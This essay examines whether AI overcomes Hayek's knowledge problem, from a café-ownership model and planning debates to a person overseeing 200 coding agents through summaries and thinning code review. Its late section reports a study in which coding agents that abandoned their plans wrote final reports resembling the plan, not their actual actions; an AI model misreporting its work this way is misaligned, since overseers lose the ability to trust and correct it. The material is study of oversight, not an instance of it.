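Brynjolfsson and Hitzig treat local knowledge about a café as a separate asset, without which the café is worth nothing. They represent Hayek's argument by assuming that this knowledge can't be transferred. Suppose headquarters owns two cafés but has reached an agreement with only the first manager. It has the knowledge to run only one, so the other adds nothing. Owning the cafés therefore gives headquarters no extra reason to invest. A manager without a café can earn nothing alone, so he has less reason to learn about his neighbourhood. The managers should therefore own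 the cafés, however large the gains from coordinating them might be.

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig then suppose that AI makes local knowledge transferable. It can make old paper records searchable and learn from traces of skilled people's work, such as transcripts and eye movements. It also finds patterns that no person knew, as in fraud detection. They think Walmart's analysts in Bentonville, Arkansas, can now learn from till records which customer always buys peppermint ice cream, something a shopkeeper might once have known better than any distant executive.

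Once headquarters can own the knowledge along with the café, the comparison depends on two numbers. The coordination multiplier, λ (lambda), is what an extra hour of a manager's effort yields when headquarters directs both cafés together, divided by what it yields when headquarters has only his café. Local autonomy, α (alpha), is the share of the second yield, from 0 to 1, that he could still get without headquarters.

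Suppose the hour yields v when the manager and headquarters run his café and no other. If headquarters owns both cafés, the orders in which he arrives after headquarters but before the other manager contribute λv/6 to his incentive. If he owns his café, those orders contribute v/6, and the orders in which he arrives before headquarters contribute αv/2. The orders in which he arrives last contribute the same either way. Central ownership therefore gives him the stronger incentive when λ/6 > 1/6 + α/2, or

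λ > 1 + 3α.

If a manager could get half the yield alone (α = 0.5), the condition requires coordination to make his effort more than 2.5 times as productive. If he could get nothing alone, any gain from coordination is enough. Headquarters' incentive is always at least as strong when it owns the cafés, so meeting the condition is sufficient for central ownership to do better. Central ownership can also do better below the threshold if headquarters' investment matters a great deal.

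The model doesn't compare the menu headquarters would choose with the one the manager would choose, so it leaves out Hayek's question. Ownership matters in it only by affecting how hard people work. It also assumes that the manager's existing knowledge can move to headquarters, but that the results of his further effort count only while he takes part. If an AI recorded whatever he learned next month, headquarters could keep it and do without him, so he would have little reason to learn it. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig warn that centralisation may weaken people's incentives to build skill, but their formula leaves out most of this effect.

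### How much headquarters can take in

Headquarters might have every café's knowledge on file and still lack the time to use it. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig therefore add a limit on processing capacity. There are now N managers with one café each, and headquarters can process only K of the cafés before it has to act. It gains from coordination only on those K. The condition becomes

λ > (N/K)(1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1)).

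For ten cafés with α = 0.5, the part in the outer brackets is 1 + 0.5 × 11/9, or about 1.61. The threshold then depends on how many cafés headquarters can handle.

| Cafés headquarters can process (K) | Coordination multiplier needed (λ) |
|---|---|
| 2 | 8.1 |
| 5 | 3.2 |
| 10 | 1.6 |

A chain whose cafés would gain threefold from coordination should therefore leave them with their managers when headquarters can handle only two or five, and take them over when it can handle all ten, even if nothing has changed at the cafés. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect AI to raise K substantially. In 2025, they wrote that models could read from a few hundred to a couple of thousand pages at once, and that search tools let them find relevant records in much larger collections. They contrast this with an estimate that a person's conscious reasoning handles as little as 60 bits a second.

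They say this condition is also sufficient but not necessary. It is less secure than the simpler one when K is below N, because they derive it by adding up all the managers' incentives. At K = 2, the total can be high because two managers have a very strong reason to invest while the other eight have hardly any. If each further hour of effort is harder for a manager than the last, the same total effort would be less of a burden spread over ten people. Central ownership might then produce less even though the condition holds. This problem disappears when headquarters can process every café, so it doesn't affect the prediction about very capable AI, but the figure of 8.1 is only a rough guide.

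### Cookies and satellites

The best historical case in the paper is Mrs. Fields Cookies. In the 1980s, its headquarters used a computer system to tell each shop when to mix dough, which varieties to bake, whether to call in extra staff and when to hand out free samples, based on forecasts of customer numbers. Debbi Fields, the co-founder, said a manager's job was "to execute the plan – not to plan". Walmart linked its stores to headquarters by satellite from 1987, and by 1991 a system generated each store's replenishment orders. Managers in Bentonville decided what each store would stock.

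Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also cite rising market concentration. The four largest retailers' share of American retail sales rose from under 15 per cent in the 1970s to over 40 per cent. Across the private sector, the corresponding share has risen by 5 to 8 percentage points since the late 1990s. Firms that invest heavily in information technology have also grown larger.

These cases show that headquarters can take over decisions that looked local, but they are weak evidence about AI. Mrs. Fields and Walmart centralised decisions with databases and forecasting rules, long before machines could learn from transcripts. Concentration doesn't measure who decides, either, since a chain with 40 per cent of the market could let every store manager choose his own stock. It also has other causes, and Brynjolfsson and Hitzig themselves report that private-equity firms' purchases of companies to add to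 ones they already owned rose from 43 per cent of buyouts in 2002 to almost 72 per cent in 2020. Their one example of an AI in charge of a business is a 2025 trial in which Anthropic let a model run a small shop, which made no profit. They accept that past trends may not predict what more powerful AI will do.

### Knowledge that flows outward

In *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, a published reply to the chapter, Goldfarb points out that a headquarters has tacit knowledge too. In a restaurant franchise, the manual often already covers local decisions. Knowledge of marketing and supply chains is harder to write down, and the people who have it work at head office. If AI can extract that knowledge, a restaurant owner could forecast demand and manage stock as well as a chain does, and might no longer need the chain. Goldfarb cites a 2025 experiment in which individuals using AI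 developed new products as well as teams without it did.

In Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's formula, this means a higher α, because the manager can achieve more alone. With ten cafés and a headquarters that can process all ten, raising α from 0.5 to 1 lifts the threshold from 1.6 to 2.2. Goldfarb also notes that Amazon's marketplace and Shopify, which provides software for online shops, coordinate payments and deliveries for millions of sellers who still run their own businesses. Where that works, sellers can get much of the benefit of coordination without giving up ownership, so λ overstates what central ownership adds.

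Brynjolfsson and Hitzig briefly concede that AI could instead favour local decision-making, but they think central control would still have the advantage where local units depend heavily on each other. Goldfarb replies that they give no reason why only the centre would have good AI, and notes that 40 per cent of American adults aged 18 to 64 had used generative AI by late 2024. This reply holds for general skill, which anyone can get from a widely available model. But a restaurant owner who can use the same model as a chain doesn't have the chain's sales records from 500 other restaurants. If the chain's advantage lies in those records, wide access to AI won't remove it.

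Goldfarb also admits to "quibbles" with the leap from a model of one organisation to conclusions about Hayek and socialism, but the objections are more serious than that. Walmart's headquarters can plan what its stores will sell because it buys from outside suppliers at prices it doesn't have to work out itself. The café model doesn't explain where such prices would come from if the whole economy were one firm.

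### What AI has picked up from skilled workers

*Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025), the best-known measurement, studied 5,172 customer-support agents at a software company. The company gave them, at different times, an AI assistant that suggested replies during customer chats. The assistant was trained on past conversations, especially on what the most successful agents wrote. On average, agents with the assistant resolved 15 per cent more problems an hour. Newer and less skilled agents gained about twice as much, while the best agents worked slightly faster but the quality of their work fell slightly. Agents with two months' experience and the assistant did as well as agents with more than six months' experience without it.

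Nobody had asked the best agents to explain what they did, and they might not have been able to. Their skill transferred to the assistant anyway, which is good evidence against the view that tacit knowledge can't leave the person who has it. The novices kept some of their improvement when the assistant was out of service, so part of the skill had passed to them too.

But this was a favourable case, because the agents worked entirely in text and the company recorded every conversation and could tell which ones had gone well. The assistant learned how to handle problems that many customers have, which isn't quite what Hayek meant by local knowledge. It couldn't take into account that one customer had moved offices that morning unless the customer typed it. The agents also remained free to ignore its suggestions, so although a centrally owned program collected the knowledge, people on the spot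 still decided whether to use it.

A similar result comes from schools, where researchers did ask the experts. In *Tutor CoPilot*, Wang and colleagues (2024) built an assistant for online tutors from experienced teachers' accounts of how they decide what to do when a pupil makes a mistake. In a randomised trial with 900 tutors and 1,800 pupils, pupils whose tutors had the assistant were 4 percentage points more likely to master a topic. The gain was 9 points for pupils of the lowest-rated tutors.

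Running a small business depends on local circumstances. *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance* (Otis et al., 2024) reports an experiment that gave some Kenyan entrepreneurs an AI adviser on WhatsApp. It had no effect on average, because those already doing well improved and those doing badly did worse. The AI could offer every shopkeeper the same sound ideas about prices and advertising, but someone still had to judge which of them suited a particular shop. Differences in that judgement probably explain part of the split, though the experiment doesn't prove it.

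### A planner that wins every time

No government has tried AI planning on a whole economy, so the only direct comparison is simulated. *Testing Centralized and Polycentric Computational Planning* (Fernández Salguero, 2026) compares a planner with two markets in invented economies with 150 industries and 140 firms. The planner received demand figures with an average error of about 3 per cent, calculated what each industry had to produce, and gave priority to essentials. In the markets, firms responded to prices over ten rounds. A scoring program then combined eleven kinds of failure, including shortages, inequality and pollution, into a single loss score.

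The planner's average loss over the first ten economies was 0.10, compared with 0.31 for the ordinary market and 0.27 for a market with extra hedging and smoother prices. The planner won in all ten economies, in five more, and in a further hundred. A search for conditions under which it would lose found none.

Most of the paper then explains why this doesn't show that planning is better. The program assigns firms to industries at random, so about 59 of the 150 industries can be expected to have no firm, and none can enter later. In a simulated fuel crisis, the ordinary market left 78 per cent of essential demand unmet, but this result reflects the missing firms more than it reflects markets. The planner works from a table of what each industry needs from the others, while the firms don't buy inputs. The program also fixes the planner's violations of people's rights at zero in advance.

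The simulation's biggest weakness as a test of Hayek's argument is that the planner receives the regions' "hidden" local information, averaged and slightly blurred, when Hayek said a planner couldn't get it. Fernández Salguero points this out and recommends giving each household, firm and official only the information they would really see. Until somebody does that, the simulation is useful mainly for showing that the arithmetic can be done quickly, since balancing 2,600 industries took less than a hundredth of a second.

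### The dispute over planning

In a recent column, Martin Sandbu, the *Financial Times*'s European economics commentator, argues that if AI fulfils even a portion of its promise, it could make possible the planned economy that people dreamt of in the twentieth century. He says AI might end up "transcending price information altogether" by predicting who wants what, and who can produce it at what cost. INDEP, a network that campaigns for democratic planning, reprints part of the column in *Financial Times Article Argues That AI Revolutionises The Socialist Calculation Debate* (2026).

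This is a better argument than Lange's, because it goes beyond solving equations. When the price of tin rises, each user has to work out what to do, but a centre with good predictions could find the users who can switch most easily and ask them to switch first. It might also protect a hospital that can't afford the new price but needs the tin more than a toy maker does.

Acemoglu (2023) argued more cautiously that AI may have changed the situation even if Hayek was right that decentralisation is desirable. In his lecture slides, *The Evidence-based Policy Path to Socialism*, Naidu points to records of individual transactions and to models of human behaviour trained on such data. He also wants a society that can experiment on itself openly, so he doesn't assume that the records already contain everything worth knowing.

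The economist Craig Pirrong gave Sandbu a rude but substantial reply in Streetwise Professor's *No, AI Will Not Solve the Knowledge Problem*. Sandbu expects AI to learn about preferences and costs from the prices of past transactions. Pirrong points out that if AI allocated resources instead, there would be no such transactions for it to learn from. Boettke makes the same point more generally in *The Wisdom of the Market*. Prices come from exchange between people who bear the cost of being wrong, so a planner can't collect them without letting the exchange happen.

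This is a strong objection to replacing all markets. It is weaker against a scheme like Lange's, whose markets for consumer goods and labour would still produce records of what people buy and where they choose to work. The planners would lose the market in machines and materials, which Mises thought indispensable. They could start with the old prices, which would be a good guide for a while. Neither side has tried to measure how long, and the answer surely differs between cement and computer chips.

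Pirrong also argues that AI is "bound by history" because it can draw only on its training data. That is less persuasive, since a model can also use this morning's stock records if somebody gives it access. His example of a worker who finds a better way to use a machine is harder to answer. The worker learns the method by doing the work, may not be able to explain it, and leaves no record of it until output rises.

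The Cosmos Institute essay argues that some tacit knowledge will stay out of AI's reach however much data it has. Self-driving cars are a difficult case for this argument, because Polanyi used driving as an example of skill that theory can't teach. The essay responds that driving is mostly seeing and moving, whereas a bank manager has to interpret people. It adds that somebody always chooses what to record. A bank might keep the transcript of a loan meeting but not the handshake, and a program trained on the transcripts is limited by that choice.

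The point about recording is right, but it proves less than the essay claims. A camera can record the handshake without anyone deciding in advance that handshakes matter. The program also only has to predict defaults better than the manager does; it doesn't have to understand the borrower as she does. In the hiring study, a crude test did better than managers who had met the applicants. The essay makes a stronger point when it says that a system may fail to detect that its existing categories no longer fit. That would matter most for new products and unfamiliar crises, where past outcomes are a poor guide.

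At least one AI company, Thinking Machines, sides with the sceptics. In a *Wall Street Journal* passage that the economist Donald Boudreaux posted on his blog (DBx, 2026), the company cites Hayek and says that central planning fails "not because of insufficient intelligence" but because productive knowledge is tacit, local, fleeting and private. Thinking Machines sells tools that let customers adapt models to their own needs, so it has a commercial interest in this argument.

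Zou (2025), in *AI, Central Planning, and Hayek's Knowledge Problem*, concedes the most to supporters of planning. He accepts that AI strengthens the case for some kinds of planning, including within firms and governments, but thinks such planning works best inside a competitive economy that supplies it with prices. He adds that even with better prediction, people would still have reasons to mislead the planner, and somebody would still have to decide what the plan should aim for.

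### Which obstacles each side is arguing about

Much of the dispute continues because the two sides are talking about different obstacles. The table shows which of the seven reasons knowledge may fail to reach a centre each side's arguments address.

| Obstacle | Argument that AI reduces it | Argument that it remains |
|---|---|---|
| Too much to read | Brynjolfsson and Hitzig: AI raises K | Boboc: too many equations |
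| Delay | Brynjolfsson and Hitzig: faster processing | Pirrong: circumstances change faster than AI can follow |
| Aggregation | Naidu: records of single transactions | Cosmos Institute: people choose what to record |
| Tacit knowledge | Brynjolfsson and Hitzig: AI learns from traces of work | Cosmos Institute, Boettke |
| Facts nobody thinks to report | Little direct argument | Cosmos Institute: alertness is hard to program |
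| Slanted reports | Little direct argument | Pirrong, Zou |
| Facts nobody has yet discovered | Naidu: open experiments | Boettke, Boboc, Zou |

The optimists have the stronger case on volume and aggregation, and the customer-support study supports much of their argument about tacit knowledge. Their opponents are strongest on discovery. But Boettke's argument that new products can't be predicted would hold even if AI could collect every fact that anyone now knows, so it doesn't rebut Brynjolfsson and Hitzig. Their model doesn't rebut his argument either, because it contains no new products.

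The optimists pay too little attention to slanted reports. In the café model, nobody lies and headquarters acquires the knowledge. That simplification is partly justified, because AI can work from till records and recorded conversations, which are harder to falsify than a report that a manager fills in. But people who know that headquarters is learning from their records have a reason to change what goes into them. A support agent who expects the company to copy her best answers and then need fewer agents might keep some of those answers to herself.

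Pirrong notes that American electricity grid operators already run something close to Lange's scheme. Power station owners submit offers that vary by location and by the hour, or sometimes by intervals of five or fifteen minutes. A central program then calculates which stations should run. The program handles the volume of offers easily, and fast enough to maintain the power supply. But it depends on offers from owners who know their own costs and can sometimes gain by overstating them, so the grid operators also need market monitors to look for suspiciously high offers.

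## Does a person who sets goals for many AI agents face the same problem?

Gosplan, the café chain and the grid operators all had to learn what other people knew. A growing number of people now direct AI agents rather than other people. An AI agent pursues a task over many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a code editor and making its own intermediate choices. A goal-setter is the person who tells the agents what to achieve and leaves the execution to them. The goal-setter sends instructions down and gets reports back, much as a planning board did.

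Suppose Ruth directs 200 coding agents at a company that sells appointment software to clinics. Some clinics have complained that patients appear in the diary twice, so she tells the agents to get rid of duplicate bookings. By lunchtime, three agents have found things she doesn't know. One finds a flaky test, an automatic check that passes on some runs and fails on others with no change to the code, and traces it to a timing fault that creates many of the duplicates. Another finds an undocumented dependency in the billing program, which counts duplicates to work out which appointments were double length. A third sees that a dialysis clinic enters every patient twice on purpose, once to reserve a chair and once to reserve a nurse.

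Hayek would have recognised all of this as local knowledge, since it concerns one test, one program and one customer. It also matters for judging whether Ruth chose the right goal. Deleting the duplicates would disrupt the billing, and the dialysis clinic's duplicates aren't mistakes. Perhaps she should have asked for a repair to the timing fault instead of a clean-up.

### The agent as foreman

In *Agents Cross the Hayekian Frontier*, Upadhyaya compares the AI agent to Hayek's foreman. Older software could use only what somebody had made explicit for it, such as a database layout or a business rule. An agent that works among one firm's files can pick up unwritten habits, such as the format everyone follows for meeting notes. If it keeps what it learns from one session to the next, its knowledge of the place accumulates as a foreman's does. The piece is a personal essay that describes commercial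 products and contains no measurements, but its main distinction, between knowing how contracts work and knowing how a particular firm handles a particular client, is useful. Ruth may understand clinics better than any of her agents and still know less about the dialysis clinic's diary.

The roles don't match exactly, though.

| | Planned economy | Ruth and her agents |
|---|---|---|
| Who sees local circumstances | Foremen and shopkeepers | The agents |
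| Who reads the reports | The planning board | Ruth |
| Who knows what the work is for | Mostly the people below | Mostly Ruth |
| What remains afterwards | Memories and a few returns | A log of every step, if the company keeps it |

### What agents can do that foremen cannot

An agent's log removes much of the aggregation problem. Details that a foreman leaves off a form may be lost for good, but the log still holds the dialysis clinic's entries a month later, so Ruth can go back to them when she thinks of a new question. She can also give the same log to a fresh copy of the agent and question it fifty times.

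An agent's log shows which files it read and what it changed, but not necessarily why the underlying model preferred one change to another. Hadfield and Koh (2025) note in *An Economy of AI Agents* that the methods used to train today's agents routinely leave their goals and behaviour opaque. Agents therefore still have something like tacit knowledge, although a developer can test a copy of an agent in ways that nobody could test a bank manager.

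Agents can also tell each other what they find without going through the person in charge. Schneier and Sanders (2026), in *AI & Humans*, describe how Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, built a research tool in which a lead agent assigns searches to other agents. These agents write their results to a shared file store, so the lead agent doesn't have to read everything. Anthropic warned that this arrangement did not yet suit tasks with many dependencies between agents. Ruth's task is of this kind, because a change to the diary can break the billing.

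In April 2026, Anthropic published a larger demonstration. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, nine agents worked in parallel on an open-ended AI safety problem and posted their findings to a common forum. They closed 97 per cent of a performance gap, while two human researchers closed 23 per cent in a week. The agents used a combined 800 hours, so the comparison isn't equal, but the result is still good evidence that agents can pool what they learn. However, the task came with a score that defined success, so nobody had to find out whether the goal itself was wrong.

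Hadfield and Koh think the usual limits on the size of firms come from traits of people that AI agents may not share. People communicate slowly, and most would rather do less work. If agents can coordinate more easily, one firm could direct far more agents than employees. But Hadfield and Koh also warn that copies of one agent may make the same mistakes. If the model behind Ruth's agents tends to treat a repeated name as an error, all 200 may delete the dialysis bookings.

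### One reader and ten million words

Ruth can follow very little of this. For example, if each of her 200 agents writes 50,000 words a day, they produce 10 million words in total. If she reads 240 words a minute for six hours, she gets through 86,400 words, or just under 1 per cent. Code is slower to read than prose, and six hours of reading would leave her little time to decide anything.

The figure for the agents' output is plausible. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 sessions in which people worked with Claude Code, the company's coding agent. Each user instruction produced an average of 2,400 words of output, so 21 instructions a day would produce about 50,000 words.

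Reading everything would take 116 people. If Ruth instead divided her time evenly, she would have less than two minutes for each agent, enough to read 432 words. That is one page about a day's output as long as a short novel. Whether that page mentions the dialysis clinic depends on how well the agent summarises its own work.

She could also read a few randomly chosen logs in full. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, propose that independent auditors select pieces of AI research and ask the people responsible to explain them. They calculate that if a quarter of the pieces are not properly understood by anyone, auditors must examine nine to have a 90 per cent chance of finding at least one of them. If the share is one in twenty, they must examine 45.

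The same arithmetic applies to Ruth's logs. If a quarter of her agents have misread the instruction, she will probably find out by reading nine logs, which will take her five days. Sampling works for faults that many agents share, but it is likely to miss a fact that appears in only one log, and Hayek's argument was mostly about facts of that kind. The dialysis clinic is in a single log, and because she reads fewer than two logs a day out of 200, she has less than a 1 per cent chance of seeing it.

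Delay is also a bigger problem for Ruth than for Hayek's planner, who was trying to keep up with changes in the outside world, such as a new use for tin. Ruth's agents change the situation themselves, because each one alters code that others depend on. If she reads about the billing program at four, other agents may have been deleting duplicates since lunch.

The agents could stop and ask her. If each of the 200 agents asks one question a day and she takes five minutes to answer it, she will need nearly 17 hours a day. It would help if the agents shared her answers, because she could then answer a question about duplicates once for all of them. Her workload would then depend on how many different questions come up, which will be few if the agents are doing the same job in different places and many if each has its own customer.

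### When the centre is an AI as well

Ruth's reading speed is fixed, but an AI centre could read as much as its owner was willing to pay for. In *What fully automated firms will look like*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel imagines a company built on this idea. He points out that Sundar Pichai, who runs Google, sees only filtered reports and dashboards about its 200,000 employees. An AI version of Pichai would have an attention span "capped only by the number of TPUs", Google's AI chips. Copies of it could replace 30,000 middle managers, review every code change and answer every customer. A central "mega-Sundar" would then absorb what the copies had learned.

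Patel says he is only 25 per cent sure that this roughly describes how such firms will work, and his claim that copies would rarely misunderstand each other is speculation. But the basic point about attention is sound. If Ruth puts a coordinating agent over the other 200, it could read all 10 million words, notice that the billing program and the dialysis clinic both rely on duplicates, and stop the deletions within minutes. In Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's terms, processing capacity would have risen. The company would use local knowledge it would otherwise have wasted, even though Ruth never heard about it.

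She would still read 86,400 words a day, and if the coordinator makes it practical to run 2,000 agents, that would be less than a tenth of 1 per cent of what they write. Patel sees the same difficulty in his imagined firm, where he expects a worse conflict than today's between an AI management that knows everything and outside shareholders who know "roughly nothing". An AI centre can therefore largely solve the problem of volume inside the firm without solving it for the person the firm is supposed to serve.

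Not reading most of what the agents write may matter more than it would in a company. Pichai doesn't read most of what Google's staff write either, and shareholders have long owned companies they barely understand, but human managers fill the layers between an owner and the work, and they usually have a fair idea of what the owner would object to.

### What only the goal-setter knows

Hayek's planner lacked knowledge of people's aims as well as of machines and stocks. In 1945, Hayek wrote that resources have to serve "ends whose relative importance only these individuals know", meaning the members of society. Ruth, who sets the agents' goals, has much of this knowledge herself. She knows that the company would rather miss a deadline than cancel a patient's treatment, and that one complaining clinic is about to renew a large contract. Like Hayek's planner, she lacks direct knowledge of the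 facts in the logs, but she knows more than the agents do about the aims their work should serve.

Hadfield and Koh think instructions to an AI agent are bound to be incomplete, as contracts are. They quote an instruction to make $1 million on a retail website within a few months, starting with $100,000, which leaves out almost everything the owner cares about, including which methods are off limits. Writing it all down isn't practical, because if outcomes differed in just twenty yes-or-no respects, the owner would have more than a million combinations to rank. Nisan and Segal found the same exponential growth with bundles of goods.

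Human employees cope with incomplete instructions because they share norms with their employer. A new programmer told to get rid of duplicate bookings would probably stop before deleting a dialysis clinic's, even without a rule about dialysis. Hadfield and Koh leave open how to build agents that fill gaps this way. A model trained on a lot of human writing may well have learned that dialysis patients need their appointments. It is less likely to have learned about the contract renewal, which Ruth may have discussed only over lunch.

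An agent that misreads a person's aims can also affect people who never instructed it. Hadfield and Koh point out that when agents shop on people's behalf, prices may stop reflecting what those people want. Prices aren't distorted if every buyer is small and the agents' mistakes are independent and cancel out, but agents built on the same model could all favour the same marketplace.

Some evidence suggests that the goal-setter's knowledge matters. Anthropic had Claude rate how well each user understood the task, using signs such as how precise the instructions were and who corrected whom. After adjusting for the type and value of the task, it found that 15 per cent of novices' sessions ended in success backed by hard evidence, such as passing tests, compared with 28 to 33 per cent for users with intermediate knowledge or better. Being a programmer mattered much less. Among sessions that produced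 code, people in software jobs reached this standard 34 per cent of the time and everyone else 29 per cent.

An accountant who has never written a program can therefore direct an agent well if she knows which rules the accounts must follow and notices when the agent mishandles a month-end case. But the evidence may be biased, because Claude judged both expertise and success from the same conversations, and a session that goes well may make its user look more expert.

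People who set goals also don't know all their aims in advance. Kiesling makes this point about households whose agents buy electricity overnight, charge the car and run the heat pump when power is cheap. She argues that such agents move Hayek's problem into the relationship between person and agent without solving it, because people often discover what they want by seeing a result they dislike. A cold bedroom is obvious the next morning, but Ruth might not learn that something is wrong until the dialysis clinic has more patients than nurses.

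The two flows of knowledge therefore depend on each other. Ruth would have made an exception for deliberate duplicates if she had known any existed, and the agent that saw them would have reported them if it had known she would care. Gogoll's developer was in much the same position as the agent, because she didn't realise that her 72-hour cache was a privacy matter. It would help a little if Ruth read more or gave the agents longer instructions, but neither side can anticipate everything the other knows.

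### How people direct agents in 2026

In practice, people hand over the details first. Anthropic estimates that Claude Code's users made about 70 per cent of the decisions about what to do but only 20 per cent of those about how to do it. Some decisions about means turn out to be about ends, even though the split between the two looks sensible. For example, an agent might delete a booking because it assumes the second entry is a mistake.

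Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) shows that users supervise Claude Code differently as they gain experience. New users let it act without approving each step in about 20 per cent of sessions, rising to over 40 per cent by their 750th session. Experienced users also interrupt it more often, in 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for new users, where a turn is the work that follows one instruction. They have stopped checking every action and step in when something looks wrong, much as officials in Chile received warnings from factories only when a local manager had failed to fix a problem.

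The reasons for stopping show that knowledge passed both ways between users and Claude. The most common reason users gave for interrupting was to supply missing technical context or corrections (32 per cent), while 5 per cent of interruptions were to change the requirements. When Claude stopped by itself, it did so to offer a choice between approaches in 35 per cent of cases and to clarify a vague request in 13 per cent. It asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest.

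These figures are reassuring about small-scale use. They can't measure how often an agent came across something important and neither it nor the person stopped. They also come from people using one tool in live sessions, where the median turn lasts about 45 seconds, not people running hundreds of agents at once.

Some people at Anthropic are already moving towards setting goals for many agents. Bodkin and colleagues quote Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, as saying the company is one step short of a stage where hundreds to thousands of agents run and people "steer by intent and monitor by exception". By Anthropic's own measure, Claude was leading 26 per cent of its research and development work in August 2026, meaning that it completed most of a task from a high-level request while a person supervised and approved the result. Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote that he barely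 looks at raw code any more.

The most detailed record of what happens to human attention comes from a software company whose technology chief set a target in June 2025 of doubling output with AI. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026. Pull requests, which are proposed changes to a program that somebody can check before they take effect, rose to 3.1 times their early 2025 level. The number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times its earlier level, so each reviewer's load doubled.

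| Share of pull requests with | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| An automated review | 19% | 84% |

For every 100 pull requests before the increase, there were about 310 afterwards. The number with a written human comment rose from 39 to about 65, but the number that no human reviewed rose from 11 to about 99. The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, and handled the extra load mainly by approving more changes without comment.

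He and colleagues found no sudden drop in quality. Developers didn't undo a larger share of changes than before, and they were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. This is evidence against the idea that someone must read everything. But these measures mostly catch code that doesn't work. A program that deleted every duplicate booking without error would pass them until the dialysis clinic complained. The company was also unusually keen on AI and put no limit on spending, so other companies may have seen smaller changes.

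Open-source projects, whose code anyone can inspect, show a similar pattern. Bodkin and colleagues studied 42 accounts that each submitted at least 300 successful pull requests in a single quarter. By mid-2026, people reviewed fewer than 30 per cent of these accounts' pull requests, or about 40 per cent in projects that were active throughout, compared with about 80 per cent for ordinary contributors who showed no sign of using AI. AI can't explain the whole difference, because people reviewed only about 50 per cent of the high-volume accounts' pull requests in early 2024, before coding agents were common. Still, people seem to check least closely where one account produces the most.

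*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) reports that 61 per cent of agent-written pull requests in popular projects have no recorded review, and that agents wrote 72 per cent of the review comments. Some maintainers may have read the code without recording a review. A study cited in *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) found that people who get involved often steer the agent instead of checking its code independently. Another study cited there found that reviewers went through 11.8 per cent more rounds of discussion on AI-written code than on code by people, so AI-written changes can take more attention when people do review them.

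People have begun to use AI to decide what to read. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) reports a survey in which 79 per cent of developers had used AI to understand a pull request or guide their review, and 25 per cent had used it to decide which changes deserved their attention. Ruth could use AI to choose which 86,400 of her 10 million words to read, but the program would have to identify a dialysis clinic she has never heard of as something she would care about.

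## How much of what AI agents learn reaches the person they report to?

Ruth can read less than 1 per cent of what her 200 agents write, so most of what she knows about their work will come from summaries. How much the summaries contain depends on how many times the agents summarise and what each one considers important.

### From a log to a page

In the usual arrangement, a lead agent divides a task among subordinate agents, or subagents. Anthropic's *Subagents in the SDK*, a guide for programmers, explains the steps. The lead writes an instruction for each subagent, which normally starts a new conversation with only that instruction and some standing project notes. The subagent reads files and runs commands, but only its final message goes back to the lead. The lead may then summarise that message when it answers the person.

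Suppose Ruth organises her agents this way, with a lead for each team of twenty and one coordinator above the ten leads.

| Who writes | Words they start from | Words they pass up |
|---|---|---|
| 200 subagents | 10,000,000 | 60,000 |
| 10 leads | 60,000 | 5,000 |
| 1 coordinator | 5,000 | 500 |

The lengths are invented, but with any similar figures the subagents do most of the cutting. Each subagent keeps one word in 167, while a lead keeps one in 12 and the coordinator one in 10. So the subagent that found the dialysis clinic decides, almost alone, whether Ruth can hear about it. If it leaves the clinic out, the lead can't put it back, because the lead never sees the log.

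Programmers who use subagents rely on relevance being easy to judge in advance. Anthropic recommends a subagent when a side task would produce search results, logs or files "you won't reference again", and Anthropic's *How and when to use subagents in Claude Code* describes the subagent as returning "only the relevant results". This works well when the lead agent only needs to find which file contains a function. It is riskier when a detail that seems irrelevant could change the goal.

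Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) reports that a lead agent with subagents did 90.2 per cent better than a single agent on the company's own research test, although such systems use about 15 times as much text as an ordinary chat. But the lead's instructions sometimes left out detail that the subagents needed. Told only to research the semiconductor shortage, one subagent studied the car-chip crisis of 2021 while two others duplicated each other's work on 2025 supply chains. *AppSci-Bench* (2026), which tests whether AI models can build other agents, found that in 29 of 292 builds the lead had a detail that the subagent needed and never passed it on. Among builds for reviewing compliance with rules, those with such a loss scored 0.18 on average, against 0.44 for the rest.

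Facts that many agents meet are also more likely to get through layers of summary. Suppose a subagent has a 30 per cent chance of mentioning any fact it has seen, and a lead has a 30 per cent chance of repeating any fact it has read. A fact in one log then has a 9 per cent chance of getting past both. A fact in all 200 logs has about a 97 per cent chance of getting past at least one lead. Real leads probably favour common facts even more, because they see those facts repeated in many messages. Ruth will almost certainly hear about the timing fault if all her agents run into it, but she probably won't hear about the dialysis clinic.

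### What the closing message covers

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, measured how much of a coding agent's work appears in its final message to the developer. They used a public collection of 5,851 sessions in which developers worked with agents on their own projects. In a typical session, the agent took 59 actions, such as reading a file or running a command, and made four claims in its final message. On average, the claims referred to 9.4 per cent of the actions. Another model, given only the final message, tried to reconstruct which kinds of action the agent had taken and scored 0.20 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match.

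A report that listed every action would be as long as the log, so a low figure isn't a fault in itself. The finding about agents that changed course is more worrying. An agent's report resembled what it had done when it followed its stated plan, but the further it departed from the plan, the more its report resembled the plan instead. An agent may well depart from its plan because it has found something unexpected, and Ruth would then get the least accurate account when there was most to learn. The measure is coarse, though, because it compares sequences of only six broad kinds of action.

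A sparse report isn't a useful sign of trouble either. Reports on code that developers later had to correct left out only 1.6 percentage points more of the agent's actions than other reports did.

### Facts that stay with one agent

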